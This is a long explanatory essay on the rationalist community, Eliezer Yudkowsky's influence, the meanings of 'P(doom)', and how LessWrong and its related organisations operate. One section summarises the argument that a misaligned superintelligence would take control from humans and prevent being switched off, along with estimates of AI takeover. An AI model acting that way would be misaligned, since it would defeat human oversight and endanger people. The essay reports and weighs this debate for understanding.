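# The Rationalist Community's Attitudes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Its Changing Estimates of AI Doom

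## Who are the rationalists, who is Eliezer Yudkowsky, and what is P(doom)?

The rationalist community is a movement that formed in the late 2000s around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong and later those of the writer Scott Alexander. Its members want to reason better, by which they mean both forming true beliefs ("epistemic rationality") and acting in ways that get them what they want ("instrumental rationality"). They draw on probability theory and on the psychology of cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make when they judge evidence. Many also think advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and preventing this is one of the community's main interests.

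Rationalists' taste for probability explains why they put numbers on their beliefs, a habit that outsiders often find odd. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Rationalists take from it the idea that belief comes in degrees, and that a person can put a number on a belief even when the event can happen only once. Someone who readily says there is a 70% chance that the train is late will not find it strange to be asked for the chance that the world will end.

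Nobody keeps a list of members, and people on the edges call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "post-rationalist". The nearest thing to a headcount is the LessWrong census, a survey the community has run occasionally since 2009. Of the 558 people who answered in 2023, three quarters were cisgender men, most were between 25 and 35, and almost half lived in the United States. They worked mainly in computing, engineering and other technical fields. The survey is long and voluntary, so respondents may differ from the many people who only read the site.

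### From Overcoming Bias to Astral Codex Ten

In November 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist, began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog sponsored by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky's essays from 2006 to 2009, on evidence, self-deception, philosophy and science, became known as the Sequences and are the rationalist community's founding texts. In February 2009 he launched LessWrong as a site where others could also post. Overcoming Bias continued as Hanson's personal blog.

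LessWrong then gained many readers through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky published serially from 2010 to 2015. In the novel, Harry approaches magic as a scientist would, and Yudkowsky used its chapters to direct readers to LessWrong. A quarter of the 1,636 readers who answered a 2013 survey had found the site through the novel.

Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular contributors, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013, and much of the community's attention followed him there. Its successor, Astral Codex Ten, opened in January 2021. The rationalists have therefore had a second centre for more than a decade that Yudkowsky neither founded nor writes, which is relevant to any claim that they simply follow Yudkowsky.

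Rationalists are easy to confuse with two neighbouring groups, effective altruists and people who work on AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, whether by giving to global health charities, improving the lives of farmed animals or reducing risks to humanity's survival. Its overlap with LessWrong is large but partial. In the 2016 LessWrong survey, 664 of 3,060 respondents, about 22%, identified as effective altruists. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, and by 2020 that share had fallen to about 8%. People who work on AI safety do so in universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Some are rationalists, effective altruists or both, but many are neither, so a survey of one of these groups can't be taken to represent the others.

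### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, dropped out of middle school because of chronic health problems and attended neither high school nor college. He founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a private nonprofit in Berkeley. He coined the term "friendly artificial intelligence", and his early work was about how to build it. In 2004, for instance, he proposed an AI that would pursue whatever people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on his work for *Superintelligence* (2014), and the standard university textbook on AI, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, also discusses it. He has since become much more pessimistic. He now puts the chance of catastrophe above 95% and campaigns for a worldwide halt to developing more powerful systems. In September 2025 he and his MIRI colleague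 Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller.

Even Yudkowsky's opponents see him as central. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for a critic to answer. They write that it does have "a central figure", and that his book comes closer than any other text to a canonical case. They are not neutral, since their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, and a field is easier to attack when one man is treated as its voice. But their description would surprise few people on either side.

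### Why a superintelligence might kill everyone

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The argument that it would be fatal starts from how companies make AI systems. They train a system rather than writing down its goals, adjusting an enormous number of internal settings until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can yet reliably tell what goals the trained system has. Alignment, which means making a system pursue what its makers or users intend, may therefore fail without anyone noticing. Such a failure is a nuisance in a weak system, but a misaligned superintelligence would have a reason to take control from humans, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. It would succeed because it would be better than humans at strategy and engineering. Even if it hated no one,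 people would die, either because they could interfere or because its industry used up the energy and materials they depend on. The people who made the mistake would be killed by it, so they could not try again. Some versions of the argument add an "intelligence explosion", an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good, in which an AI that improves AI could go from below human ability to far above it before anyone had time to respond.

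People disagree with different steps of this argument. Russell and Norvig point out that some problems may be so hard computationally that extra intelligence helps little, which would prevent an explosion. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and well-known contributor to LessWrong, takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously but has not been persuaded that it is the strong default, since firms might solve enough of the problem just to sell a good product. He also thinks that AI systems that did take over might care about humans a little, which could be enough to keep most people alive. Barnett and colleagues object that the evidence offered is, in their view, vague theory illustrated by parables and analogies. That is a fair description of much of the book, but the objection is weaker than it sounds, because no one can run the experiment in advance and those who expect things to go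 well must also reason about a machine that nobody has yet built. The thin evidence does explain how reasonable people can draw probabilities from the same argument that differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Where the term P(doom) comes from

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) means the probability of A. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a critique of the use of P(doom), traces the term to an inside joke in rationalist circles at the end of the 2000s.

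The earliest use of "p(doom)" that anyone seems to have found is a jibe in a LessWrong comment from May 2009. Tim Tyler, a programmer, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated it. He was writing about predictions of the end of the world in general, and he suspected that the people who made them enjoyed the attention or wanted to play the hero. He used the term again the following year, when he warned readers against taking an estimate from an organisation that wanted their money to save the world, meaning the institute that is now MIRI. Other users voted that comment down to minus four.

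How the expression got from there into general use is unclear. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, used it in late 2021 in a published series of discussions with MIRI staff, but LessWrong users who searched for uses in the years between found none. Journalists took it up in 2023, and "what's your P(doom)?" became a question for chief executives and podcast guests. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had begun to warn publicly of AI's dangers.

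Cosmos Institute compares these numbers with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 went through parish death records and found that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could repeat his calculation, but nobody can do the same for a P(doom) because there are no past superintelligences to count. Rationalists would mostly accept this and reply that P(doom) was only ever meant to express how strongly someone believes something. Christiano asks people to treat his figures as having half a significant figure, and says that on different days he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question. A ten-point change in one person's estimate may therefore not reflect a change in what they believe.

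### Three choices inside every figure

People who give a P(doom) are often answering different questions. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the things the term can mean: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches humans in every area), or that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence. Someone who doubts that today's kind of AI will ever reach AGI, but thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill us, could give a tiny figure for the next decade and a very high one for superintelligence.

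Most of the confusion is about which outcome counts as doom. Extinction is a clear case, but philosophers who write about "existential" risk, such as Toby Ord, mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes what is usually called disempowerment, a future in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, under AI systems they can never again overrule. A reader of King's essay illustrated the confusion with an imagined conversation. Alice says her P(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob, who takes doom to mean death, replies that his is 5% and that AI is worth the risk. Bob also thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but he is willing to accept it. They agree almost exactly about what will happen and disagree about whether such a future is acceptable, but they leave believing that they disagree about the facts.

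A small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, that movement's main discussion site, asked which meaning of "doom" people had in mind. Respondents saw a scale of futures and chose the mildest one they still counted as doom. The scale ran from mass suffering and extinction, through intermediate cases (an AI keeps a thousand humans alive in a space station forever), to a bloodless takeover after which human welfare rises fast. Of the 21 who answered, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. Twenty-one volunteers are too few to establish what a movement means by a word, and most of them were presumably effective altruists, although the organiser also invited LessWrong users. But if even a fifth of people use a broader definition, an average of everyone's estimates can be misleading. One respondent put the chance of a catastrophe with mass deaths, given AGI, at 15%, and the chance of disempowerment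 without mass deaths at 60%. That person's P(doom) is 15% on the majority's definition and 75% on the broad one.

Christiano's estimates show the same spread in more detail. He set them out in April 2023, after people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast, and each of the four could reasonably be called P(doom). He put the probability of an AI takeover, deadly or not, at 22%, and the probability that most humans die because of one at 11%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, either from a takeover or from something else, such as a more destructive war. He gave a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly spoils its future within those ten years. That figure combines the 22% for takeover, another 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other permanent damage, such as a lasting dictatorship. Newspapers rounded the 46% up and reported it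 as a 50% chance of doom.

The time limit also matters, because the chance of something happening by a given date can only grow as the date gets later. Surveys usually state a limit. In one question of a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within the next 100 years, and the median answer was 5%. People mostly leave the limit out in conversation. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman uses P(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills us.

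The third choice is whether the figure is conditional, meaning that it assumes somebody builds superintelligence, or also allows for the possibility that nobody does.

A made-up example shows how much honest answers can differ. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of doom if superintelligence is built, an 80% chance that somebody builds it by 2100, and a 40% chance that somebody builds it by 2040. Suppose also that any doom would come soon after superintelligence is built, and that AI could cause doom in no other way. The unconditional probability of doom by a given date is then the chance of superintelligence by that date multiplied by the chance of doom given superintelligence.

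| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence? | stated directly | 50% |
| What is the chance of doom by 2100? | 80% × 50% | 40% |
| What is the chance of doom by 2040? | 40% × 50% | 20% |

This person can truthfully report 50%, 40% or 20% without changing their mind about anything.

The same arithmetic applies when comparing estimates over time. If this person's timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a stated level) shorten, so that their chance of superintelligence by 2040 goes from 40% to 70%, their chance of doom by 2040 rises from 20% to 35%. This happens even though the conditional figure is still 50% and they think alignment is as hard as before. Judging whether the community has become more pessimistic therefore requires knowing which of these figures went up.

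Real beliefs are more complicated than the table, because the danger may depend on when superintelligence is built. Someone who thinks researchers need time might put the chance of doom at 70% if it is built before 2040 and 30% if it is built between then and 2100. If they give each period a 40% chance of being when it is built, their P(doom) for 2100 is still 40%, but their P(doom) for 2040 becomes 28%.

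Estimates also depend on how hard people expect humanity to try to prevent a catastrophe, though they rarely state this assumption. Christiano's 22% for a takeover includes 15 points for AI systems that humans build directly, and the rest is for systems that those systems build in turn. The 15% allows for the efforts he expects people to make. With no effort to prevent a takeover, he said, it would be more like 50%. Two people with the same view of the technology can therefore give very different answers if only one of them expects governments to step in.

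### Is the number worth asking for?

King would drop the term altogether, and not only because it is ambiguous. He argues that P(doom) has become a password for people who worry about AI, that a high figure can serve as a sign of belonging, and that this gets in the way of working out the real probability. *In partial defence of p(doom)* treats it as a quick way to learn where a conversation should start. If an employee of an AI company answers 80%, there is no need to argue about whether the danger is real, and the talk can turn to what someone in that job ought to do. The essay concedes that the number is not much use between two rationalists who already know the basics.

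The number does seem to work for sorting people into broad groups. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark gave a figure above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%. Different definitions could not explain a gap that large, though they could fully explain one between 30% and 50%. The defence also gives some unintended support to King's worry about belonging. Its author takes an answer below 1% as a sign that the speaker probably does not know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". Where people expect that reaction, some will give a higher number than they believe or keep their answer to themselves, so a survey will overstate the group's real estimates.

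### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

The distinction between independent impressions and all-things-considered views is relevant to Yudkowsky's influence. A person's independent impression is what they would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, before taking other people's beliefs into account. Their all-things-considered view is what they believe after doing so. Deference means moving one's estimate towards someone else's because that person holds it. Changing one's estimate because someone offers a convincing new argument is not deference.

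In June 2024, for example, Geoffrey Hinton, who is not a rationalist, gave two estimates of the chance of catastrophe. His independent impression was above 50%, but his all-things-considered estimate was 10 to 20% because other experts he respected were less worried. A journalist could accurately quote either figure.

The idea goes back to the community's first years. According to the EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Independent impression*, a reader of Overcoming Bias named Rolf Nelson complained in a comment that there was no accepted term for the opinion a person holds before taking other people's opinions into account. Hal Finney, another contributor, then asked readers to suggest a name, and Yudkowsky's suggestion stuck. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed on LessWrong that members explicitly separate such opinions from those they hold after considering other people's.

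Deference distorts averages. Suppose three people are estimating P(doom), and on their own one would say 90% and the other two 10% each, for an average of about 37%. If the one at 90% speaks first, the second might split the difference and say 50%. The third, averaging their own 10% with the two figures they have heard, would also say 50%. The average of the stated figures is now 63%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The two who deferred may have behaved sensibly, if they had reason to think the first speaker well informed. But an observer could mistake them for independent pessimists, when they gave high figures only because of the first speaker. If the first speaker is Yudkowsky and the others are members who respect him, a survey of the community would partly measure his opinion, and it could not show how much unless it asked for independent impressions separately.

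Even that might not be enough. The EA Forum records that Robin Hanson objected at the time that there are many degrees of indirectness between what one has checked and what one has merely heard. It is unclear, for example, whether a fact half-remembered from an encyclopaedia is an impression or a belief. The difficulty is greater with AI risk because so many members first learned about it from Yudkowsky's essays. A reader who works through his arguments, finds them sound and arrives at a P(doom) of 80% has formed an independent impression without deferring to anyone, but might not have reached that number if someone else had written the introduction.

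## How do LessWrong, the Bay Area organisations and the meetups work, and who runs them?

What members read after their introduction to AI risk, whoever wrote it, depends a good deal on which posts LessWrong shows them. Yudkowsky no longer chooses those posts. The staff of Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit, run the site and make some of the choices. Users decide most of the rest by voting, though some votes count far more than others.

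### How a post gains attention

Anyone can read LessWrong, and anyone with a free account can submit a post. Moderators, most of whom work for Lightcone, read each newcomer's first post and first comment before they appear. In LessWrong's guide for new users, the lead moderator advises newcomers to open clearly, show that they know what the site has already discussed, and avoid the reasoning errors described in the Sequences. Moderators hold posts about AI to a higher standard because so many newcomers now want to write them. They list rejected submissions on a public page, without the author's name, so that other users can check the moderators' judgement. Moderators also watch an accepted newcomer's next few contributions. They can warn users, limit how often they post, or ban them.

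Yudkowsky has no official part in this vetting, but his essays matter more here than anywhere else in the process, because moderators treat them as background that contributors should know. Users may question common positions on the site as long as they respond to the existing arguments. Most specialist forums ask for something similar, but on LessWrong it can mean catching up on Yudkowsky's essays, which originally ran to about 700 posts. The moderators suggest starting with a selection of 50.

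Language models have made vetting much more work. Lightcone Infrastructure reported in a December 2025 fundraising appeal that the amount of new content had more than tripled and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. Staff rebuilt their moderation software, which they estimate cut the time they spend by about 40%.

Moderators classify each published post as a "frontpage" post or a "personal blogpost". A frontpage post should interest a broad range of readers, still be worth reading in a few years, and explain something rather than try to persuade. Personal posts can be about anything, including politics, current events and quarrels within the community, but the homepage hides them unless a reader chooses to see them. A call to join a protest against AI companies would therefore normally be a personal post, while an essay on why AI systems might develop unintended goals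 could go on the front page. When moderators took over this sorting, one user complained that writers had lost all say in where their posts went.

Then the voting starts. An upvote is supposed to mean "I want to see more of this" and a downvote the opposite. Users can vote normally or hold the button down for a strong vote. A post's karma is the total of these votes, and a user's karma is the total for everything they have written. The more karma users have, the more their own votes are worth. jimrandomh, one of the site's developers, gives the full scale, from which these rows come:

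| User's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Among the 2023 census respondents who reported their karma, the median was 20, so a typical respondent could change a post's score by at most two points. If twenty people with no karma upvote a post and two people with 25,000 karma each strongly downvote it, the votes cancel out.

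The scale does flatten out, with a strong vote rising only from 9 points at 10,000 karma to 16 at 500,000. The site's developers defend the weighting by arguing that voting elsewhere on the internet depends on who turns up when something becomes popular. That seems right, since LessWrong would be different if a post that went viral on social media could bring in a thousand voters with equal power. But people earn karma by writing things that earlier voters liked, so if those voters shared an opinion about AI, the weighting could help to preserve it.

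LessWrong partly separates votes on quality from votes on agreement. Comments have both, so a reader can upvote a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Posts have only the quality vote. Readers are supposed to upvote a post they think is well argued but wrong, and presumably not everyone remembers to. The rules also forbid fake accounts, mass-downvoting another user, and asking friends for votes.

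The homepage's list of latest posts balances karma against age, so posts with more karma stay visible longer. In 2025 Lightcone added a feed that picks from old and new writing according to what each reader seems to want. Lightcone's chief, Oliver Habryka, was not yet satisfied with the feed and thought it showed him too many old posts.

About three times a week, moderators also mark a frontpage post as "curated", which sends it to a mailing list. In January 2025 the list had more than 30,000 subscribers, and typically over half of them opened the email, so being curated helps an unknown writer a great deal. Users' votes may draw a moderator's attention to a post, but the staff choose which posts to curate.

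### The annual review

LessWrong reviews its posts when they are about a year old, because high karma can simply mean that a post was timely. According to LessWrong, users cast preliminary votes for two weeks, and any post with two votes advances. People then review and debate the posts for four weeks, and a post needs at least one written review to reach the final vote. That vote lasts two weeks and uses quadratic voting, in which each further vote for the same post uses up more of a voter's fixed budget than the one before, which encourages voters to spread their support.

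Anyone may write a review, but only users whose accounts are old enough may vote. Karma also affects voting power. In earlier years, users with at least 1,000 karma had three times the voting power of others, but *The 2023 LessWrong Review* replaced this jump with a gradual increase. The site displays the top fifty or so posts prominently for the following year, and it has printed some past winners as books.

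*The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) gives the standings for posts from 2022 after the nomination stage, when 339 were in the running. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" was first, his "Death With Dignity" post was second, and Paul Christiano's reply, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", was fourth. These were not the final results, but they show that voters thought both sides of the argument worth keeping, so Yudkowsky's first place does not by itself show that they agreed with his conclusions.

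None of LessWrong's published rules gives Yudkowsky a special vote or a veto. As a popular author he presumably has one of the stronger votes, but so do popular authors who disagree with him. He once had more power over the site, and in 2010 he used it to delete a post about a thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk and ban discussion of it. He set up LessWrong as the property of MIRI, which is still the legal party to its terms of use, but Lightcone now runs the site.

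### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone describes itself as a leader of the rationality, AI safety and existential risk communities. Habryka runs it with Rafe Kennedy. Besides LessWrong, it operates the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research whose posts also appear on LessWrong. It also operates Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet in a former Berkeley hotel. Outside organisations run nearly all the events there and pay rent.

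LessWrong's guide for new users says that the site's staff work there mainly because they want powerful AI to turn out well. In 2025 Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures that describes how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years, and Lightcone counted more than nine million views. It also made the website and some of the publicity for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. So the company that moderates the community's main forum has also helped promote its founder's case to the public. Habryka disagrees with some of what he promotes, including the timelines in *AI 2027*, which he thinks are too short. He guesses that Lightcone deserves about 30% of the credit for the impact of *AI 2027* and about 7% for that of the book. These figures come from an appeal for donations, which is a reason to treat them as optimistic.

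Lightcone's finances are precarious. In 2025 Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million. LessWrong and the other projects cost about $1.7 million more, and interest deferred from 2024 added another $1 million. Donors covered the $3.1 million shortfall. For 2026 Lightcone needed about $2 million, and Habryka warned that if it raised less than $1.4 million, he expected to close the organisation and sell Lighthaven. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* records $1,457,155 in donations, just above that minimum, though supporters could also give in other ways.

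Lightcone has few large funders left. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, no longer supports it. Eli Rose, who evaluated Lightcone there, has said that the foundation's main donor pulled out of the whole area before his team had decided whether to continue, and that he still thought LessWrong had done a lot of good. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had also given Lightcone money, and its bankruptcy administrators tried to recover about $5 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for a settlement. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone's main remaining institutional funder, and in return for his help Lightcone will for some time receive only half of what it would otherwise get from the fund. Most of the rest has to come from individuals, many of them LessWrong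 users.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Habryka, advises against donating to Lightcone because he thinks it uses its resources in ways the community would not endorse. One of his complaints is that Lighthaven, the community's main venue, hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Samin saw this as helping someone whose work endangers the world. The event is also some evidence that the people who run Lighthaven do not reserve it for those who share Yudkowsky's views.

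### MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality

MIRI is the oldest of the three organisations and the one Yudkowsky still works for. For most of its history it did mathematical research on alignment, but in 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023, when Soares, who had run the institute until then, became president. In late 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to match the first $1.6 million, so MIRI and Lightcone depend partly on the same funder.

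The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of MIRI in 2012. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded it to teach the ideas of the Sequences in person, and Salamon is its president. Its workshops last several days, and participants practise techniques for noticing biases, changing habits and making decisions. CFAR held about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020 and began to offer a revised programme in 2025. Lightcone was also legally part of CFAR for some years. Some of CFAR's funding has come from the same circle of donors as MIRI's. Tallinn, for example, paid for Estonian students to attend.

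CFAR had offered to teach anyone to think better, but in 2016 it decided to concentrate on people who were trying to reduce AI risk. That change is relevant to how opinions about AI spread, though it does not mean CFAR taught people what to conclude. Jennifer Kahn attended a workshop before the change and wrote about it in the *New York Times Magazine* in January 2016. She found that some of the techniques helped her to change her own habits, but she also complained of groupthink, jargon and a lack of privacy. CFAR's own randomised trial, with 50 participants, found that those who went to a workshop became less neurotic and more confident in their abilities. The trial relied on reports from participants and people close to them, and it did not test whether anyone's beliefs had become more accurate.

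### Group houses, meetups and conferences

The community's offline life is most intense in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members have shared houses to save money and live among people like themselves. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes the first of these houses, Benton House, which aimed to recruit talented young rationalists. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved in. He told himself each morning that the future of the universe depended on him getting out of bed and learning to program. Brennan credits the community with helping him learn real skills and become less depressed. People from groups like Benton House told Brennan about learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing calibration games, in which players give probabilities for their answers and practise being right as often as they expect to be.

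Brennan, a rationalist, writes that Yudkowsky has stayed out of community-building all along, from Benton House to Lightcone. Some other houses and groups went badly wrong, and Brennan interviewed ten people connected to them. The best known are the Zizians, a small group whom the authorities and the press have linked to six violent deaths. Most group houses are nothing like the Zizians. Brennan found that groups stayed healthier when members worked on something outside themselves, such as software or papers for publication, and got into trouble when they spent ten hours at a time analysing one another.

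Elsewhere, people usually take part by going to meetups, which volunteers organise in cities around the world. Some groups practise reasoning exercises, others just talk, and many do both. *Open Thread 413* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, also points readers to meetups around the world, which LessWrong's events page lists alongside its own. A group whose members came through the blog may include people who have read little of Yudkowsky.

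Rationalists in many cities also hold a Secular Solstice, the closest thing the community has to a shared ritual. It is a midwinter evening of songs and speeches for people who want some of what a religious festival provides without the religion. The programme usually moves from light into darkness and back, and the dark part often deals with death and the possible end of humanity.

Most people in the census did not take part in the community in person. Of those who answered the question in 2023, 60.1% had never attended a LessWrong meetup, 25.8% had been once or a few times and 14.1% went regularly. Another 4.2% regularly organised meetups, or roughly one organiser for every three regular attenders. Only 17.8% had ever been to a Secular Solstice. When asked whether physical contact with the community was otherwise part of their everyday life, 73.0% said no, 14.8% said sometimes and 12.2%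 said all the time. The census did not ask about group houses, but only 17.5% of respondents lived mainly with roommates of any kind.

Even these figures probably overstate how many LessWrong readers take part, because casual readers are less likely to fill in the census, and Lightcone counted 4.2 million visitors to the site in 2025. But the people in daily contact with other rationalists include many who run the institutions, write the popular posts and give interviews, so a small group could shape what everyone else reads even if it isn't typical of them.

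Lightcone's annual conference, LessOnline, brings many of these writers together. More than 600 people came to Lighthaven for it in 2025. Regular guests include Yudkowsky, Alexander, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and writers from outside the community, such as the economist Scott Sumner. The 360 people who filled in the feedback form gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10. It made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000, and Lightcone expected to keep holding it.

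A second event shows how directly a physical gathering can change the website. In a programme called Inkhaven, 41 writers paid to live at Lighthaven for all of November 2025 and publish something every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts that appeared on LessWrong that month, or 28%. Their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's, and made up 11 of the month's top 20. Lightcone takes this as a sign of quality, and it may be right, since it invited good writers and gave them a month to write. Some of the extra karma may also have come from people who had met the writers, but we can't tell from the totals how much.

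Some gatherings are specifically about AI safety. In October 2026 Marketplace, an American public-radio programme about business, described a picnic in a San Francisco park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Dony Christie, a community organiser, chose the spot hoping that employees of the two companies might meet there and agree to slow down. About two dozen people came during the afternoon, from AI startups, large technology firms, research nonprofits and activist groups.

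They disagreed about what to do. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, thought safety was an engineering problem and that better cybersecurity would help a lot, though she also wanted countries to cooperate on slowing the race. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, wanted development of advanced AI to stop altogether. Matthew Khoriaty wanted strict regulation and legal liability. He had turned down a job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year to take a safety fellowship that paid about a third as much.

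Everyone the reporter spoke to at the picnic felt that time was short, but the event was advertised as a discussion of calls to slow AI down, so people who thought the subject absurd had little reason to come. The account covers one afternoon among people interested in AI safety, and it is unclear from it how many of them were rationalists or what any of them thought of Yudkowsky.

### What close ties could do to opinions

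There is good evidence that the most active members have close ties. In the 2023 census, 15.6% of respondents were or had been in a romantic relationship with someone they met through the community. Brennan's interviewees included former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. Personal ties also overlap with funding. About half of the people who recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund have had to stand aside from decisions about Lightcone because, according to Habryka, his staff are friends with many of them. Lightcone also helped to build the fund's system for allocating grants. Mowshowitz, who ranked Lightcone first among the charities he reviewed, disclosed that he sat on CFAR's board and had known everyone involved for years.

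The people who made these disclosures and recusals deserve credit. Still, someone who wanted to argue publicly that AI risk was exaggerated might have to contradict a partner, a landlord and a possible funder at once.

It is harder to show that such ties have changed anyone's estimate of doom. They could do so through repetition, since someone with four worried housemates may count four separate opinions even if all of them came from the same post. Disagreement could also become tiring, so that doubters stop voicing their doubts and each comes to think they are alone. Both explanations are plausible but conjectural.

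A third possibility is that people who find the talk of extinction silly go to one meetup and never return. Those who remain would then be more worried than the average reader, even if nobody had changed their mind. A visitor to a Berkeley house would see the same agreement whether its residents had persuaded one another or had moved in together because they already agreed.

The clearest evidence that a close group can change its members' beliefs comes from Leverage Research, an organisation on the edge of the community, though the beliefs were not about AI. Staff there spent long sessions examining one another's minds. According to Brennan, they began to speak of "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that seemed to pass between people, and over time many came to see the occult as a real force. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people there, told Brennan that rationalists "do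 outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Brennan looked for groups that had failed, so these cases show that such a drift can happen but not how often it does. Leverage was also far more closed than a monthly meetup.

A 2023 Open Philanthropy survey offers some evidence about what draws people into work on AI risk. It asked about 350 people whose work on global catastrophic risks the funder thought promising which of a long list of influences had mattered most to them. About 125 chose 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, and about 90 chose university groups. About 45 chose Yudkowsky's writing and about 40 the rest of LessWrong. Open Philanthropy picked the respondents, many of whom were probably effective altruists, and asked about their careers rather than their P(doom). Still, the results suggest that personal contact and career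 advice brought more of these people into the field than Yudkowsky's writing did.

The census could help answer this, since the same people answer questions about meetups and about the chances of various catastrophes. But if regular attenders were more pessimistic, either persuasion or self-selection could explain it. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask newcomers for their estimates before their first meetup and again a year later, and compare them with similar readers who had not attended.

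## Where does Yudkowsky's standing come from, and do members treat him as a leader?

Yudkowsky has little formal power over the rationalist community, and most of his authority comes from his writing. Many members learned to reason from his essays, and others found the community through his novel. He was also warning about AI long before most members had thought about it. A member can respect him for all of this and still think he is wrong about AI doom.

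### The Sequences, the novel and an early warning

The Sequences gave rationalists a shared vocabulary, which they use as casually as economists use "opportunity cost". Respondents to the 2023 LessWrong census most often named "making beliefs pay rent" and "I notice I am confused" as the lesson they used most, with 14 mentions each. Yudkowsky popularised both phrases. The first means that a belief should lead you to expect some things and not others, and that you can drop it if it doesn't. The second means treating your confusion as a sign that something you believe is false.

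The census also asks how much of the Sequences people have read. In 2023, 552 people answered this question, and in 2024, 270 did.

| Share of the Sequences read | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or nearly all | 38.2% | 41.1% |
| About three quarters | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| About half | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| About a quarter or less | 26.4% | 21.1% |
| Only the selected highlights | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| None | 9.2% | 9.6% |

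These are high figures for such a long work. For comparison, 25.0% of respondents in 2023 had read all or nearly all of the *Codex*, a collection of Scott Alexander's essays. The apparent rise in 2024 probably means little. The number of respondents halved that year, and more of them had taken earlier surveys, so the sample may just have contained a larger share of devoted readers. Such readers must be overrepresented in both years to some extent.

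*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* was the largest source of referrals in both the 2023 and 2024 surveys. It brought in 28.5% of respondents in 2023 and 21.9% in 2024, compared with 16.3% and 17.3% for Alexander's blogs. The novel still brings in readers about ten years after Yudkowsky finished it. Of the 42 people in the 2024 survey who had joined within the past year and said how they arrived, eight came through the novel and nine through Alexander. Newcomers now seem about as likely to arrive through Alexander as through the novel, although 42 people are too few to be sure.

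The third source of Yudkowsky's standing is that he took AI risk seriously early. In "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he wrote that he had been working on the problem for 21 years, while other effective altruists had noticed it only seven years before and the general public only two years before. He complained that nobody else could yet have written the list, even though his health was poor and he had tried hard to find people to replace him. He credits Nick Bostrom with seeing the importance of alignment three years before he did, but Bostrom wrote mainly for academics, while Yudkowsky wrote for the people who became LessWrong.

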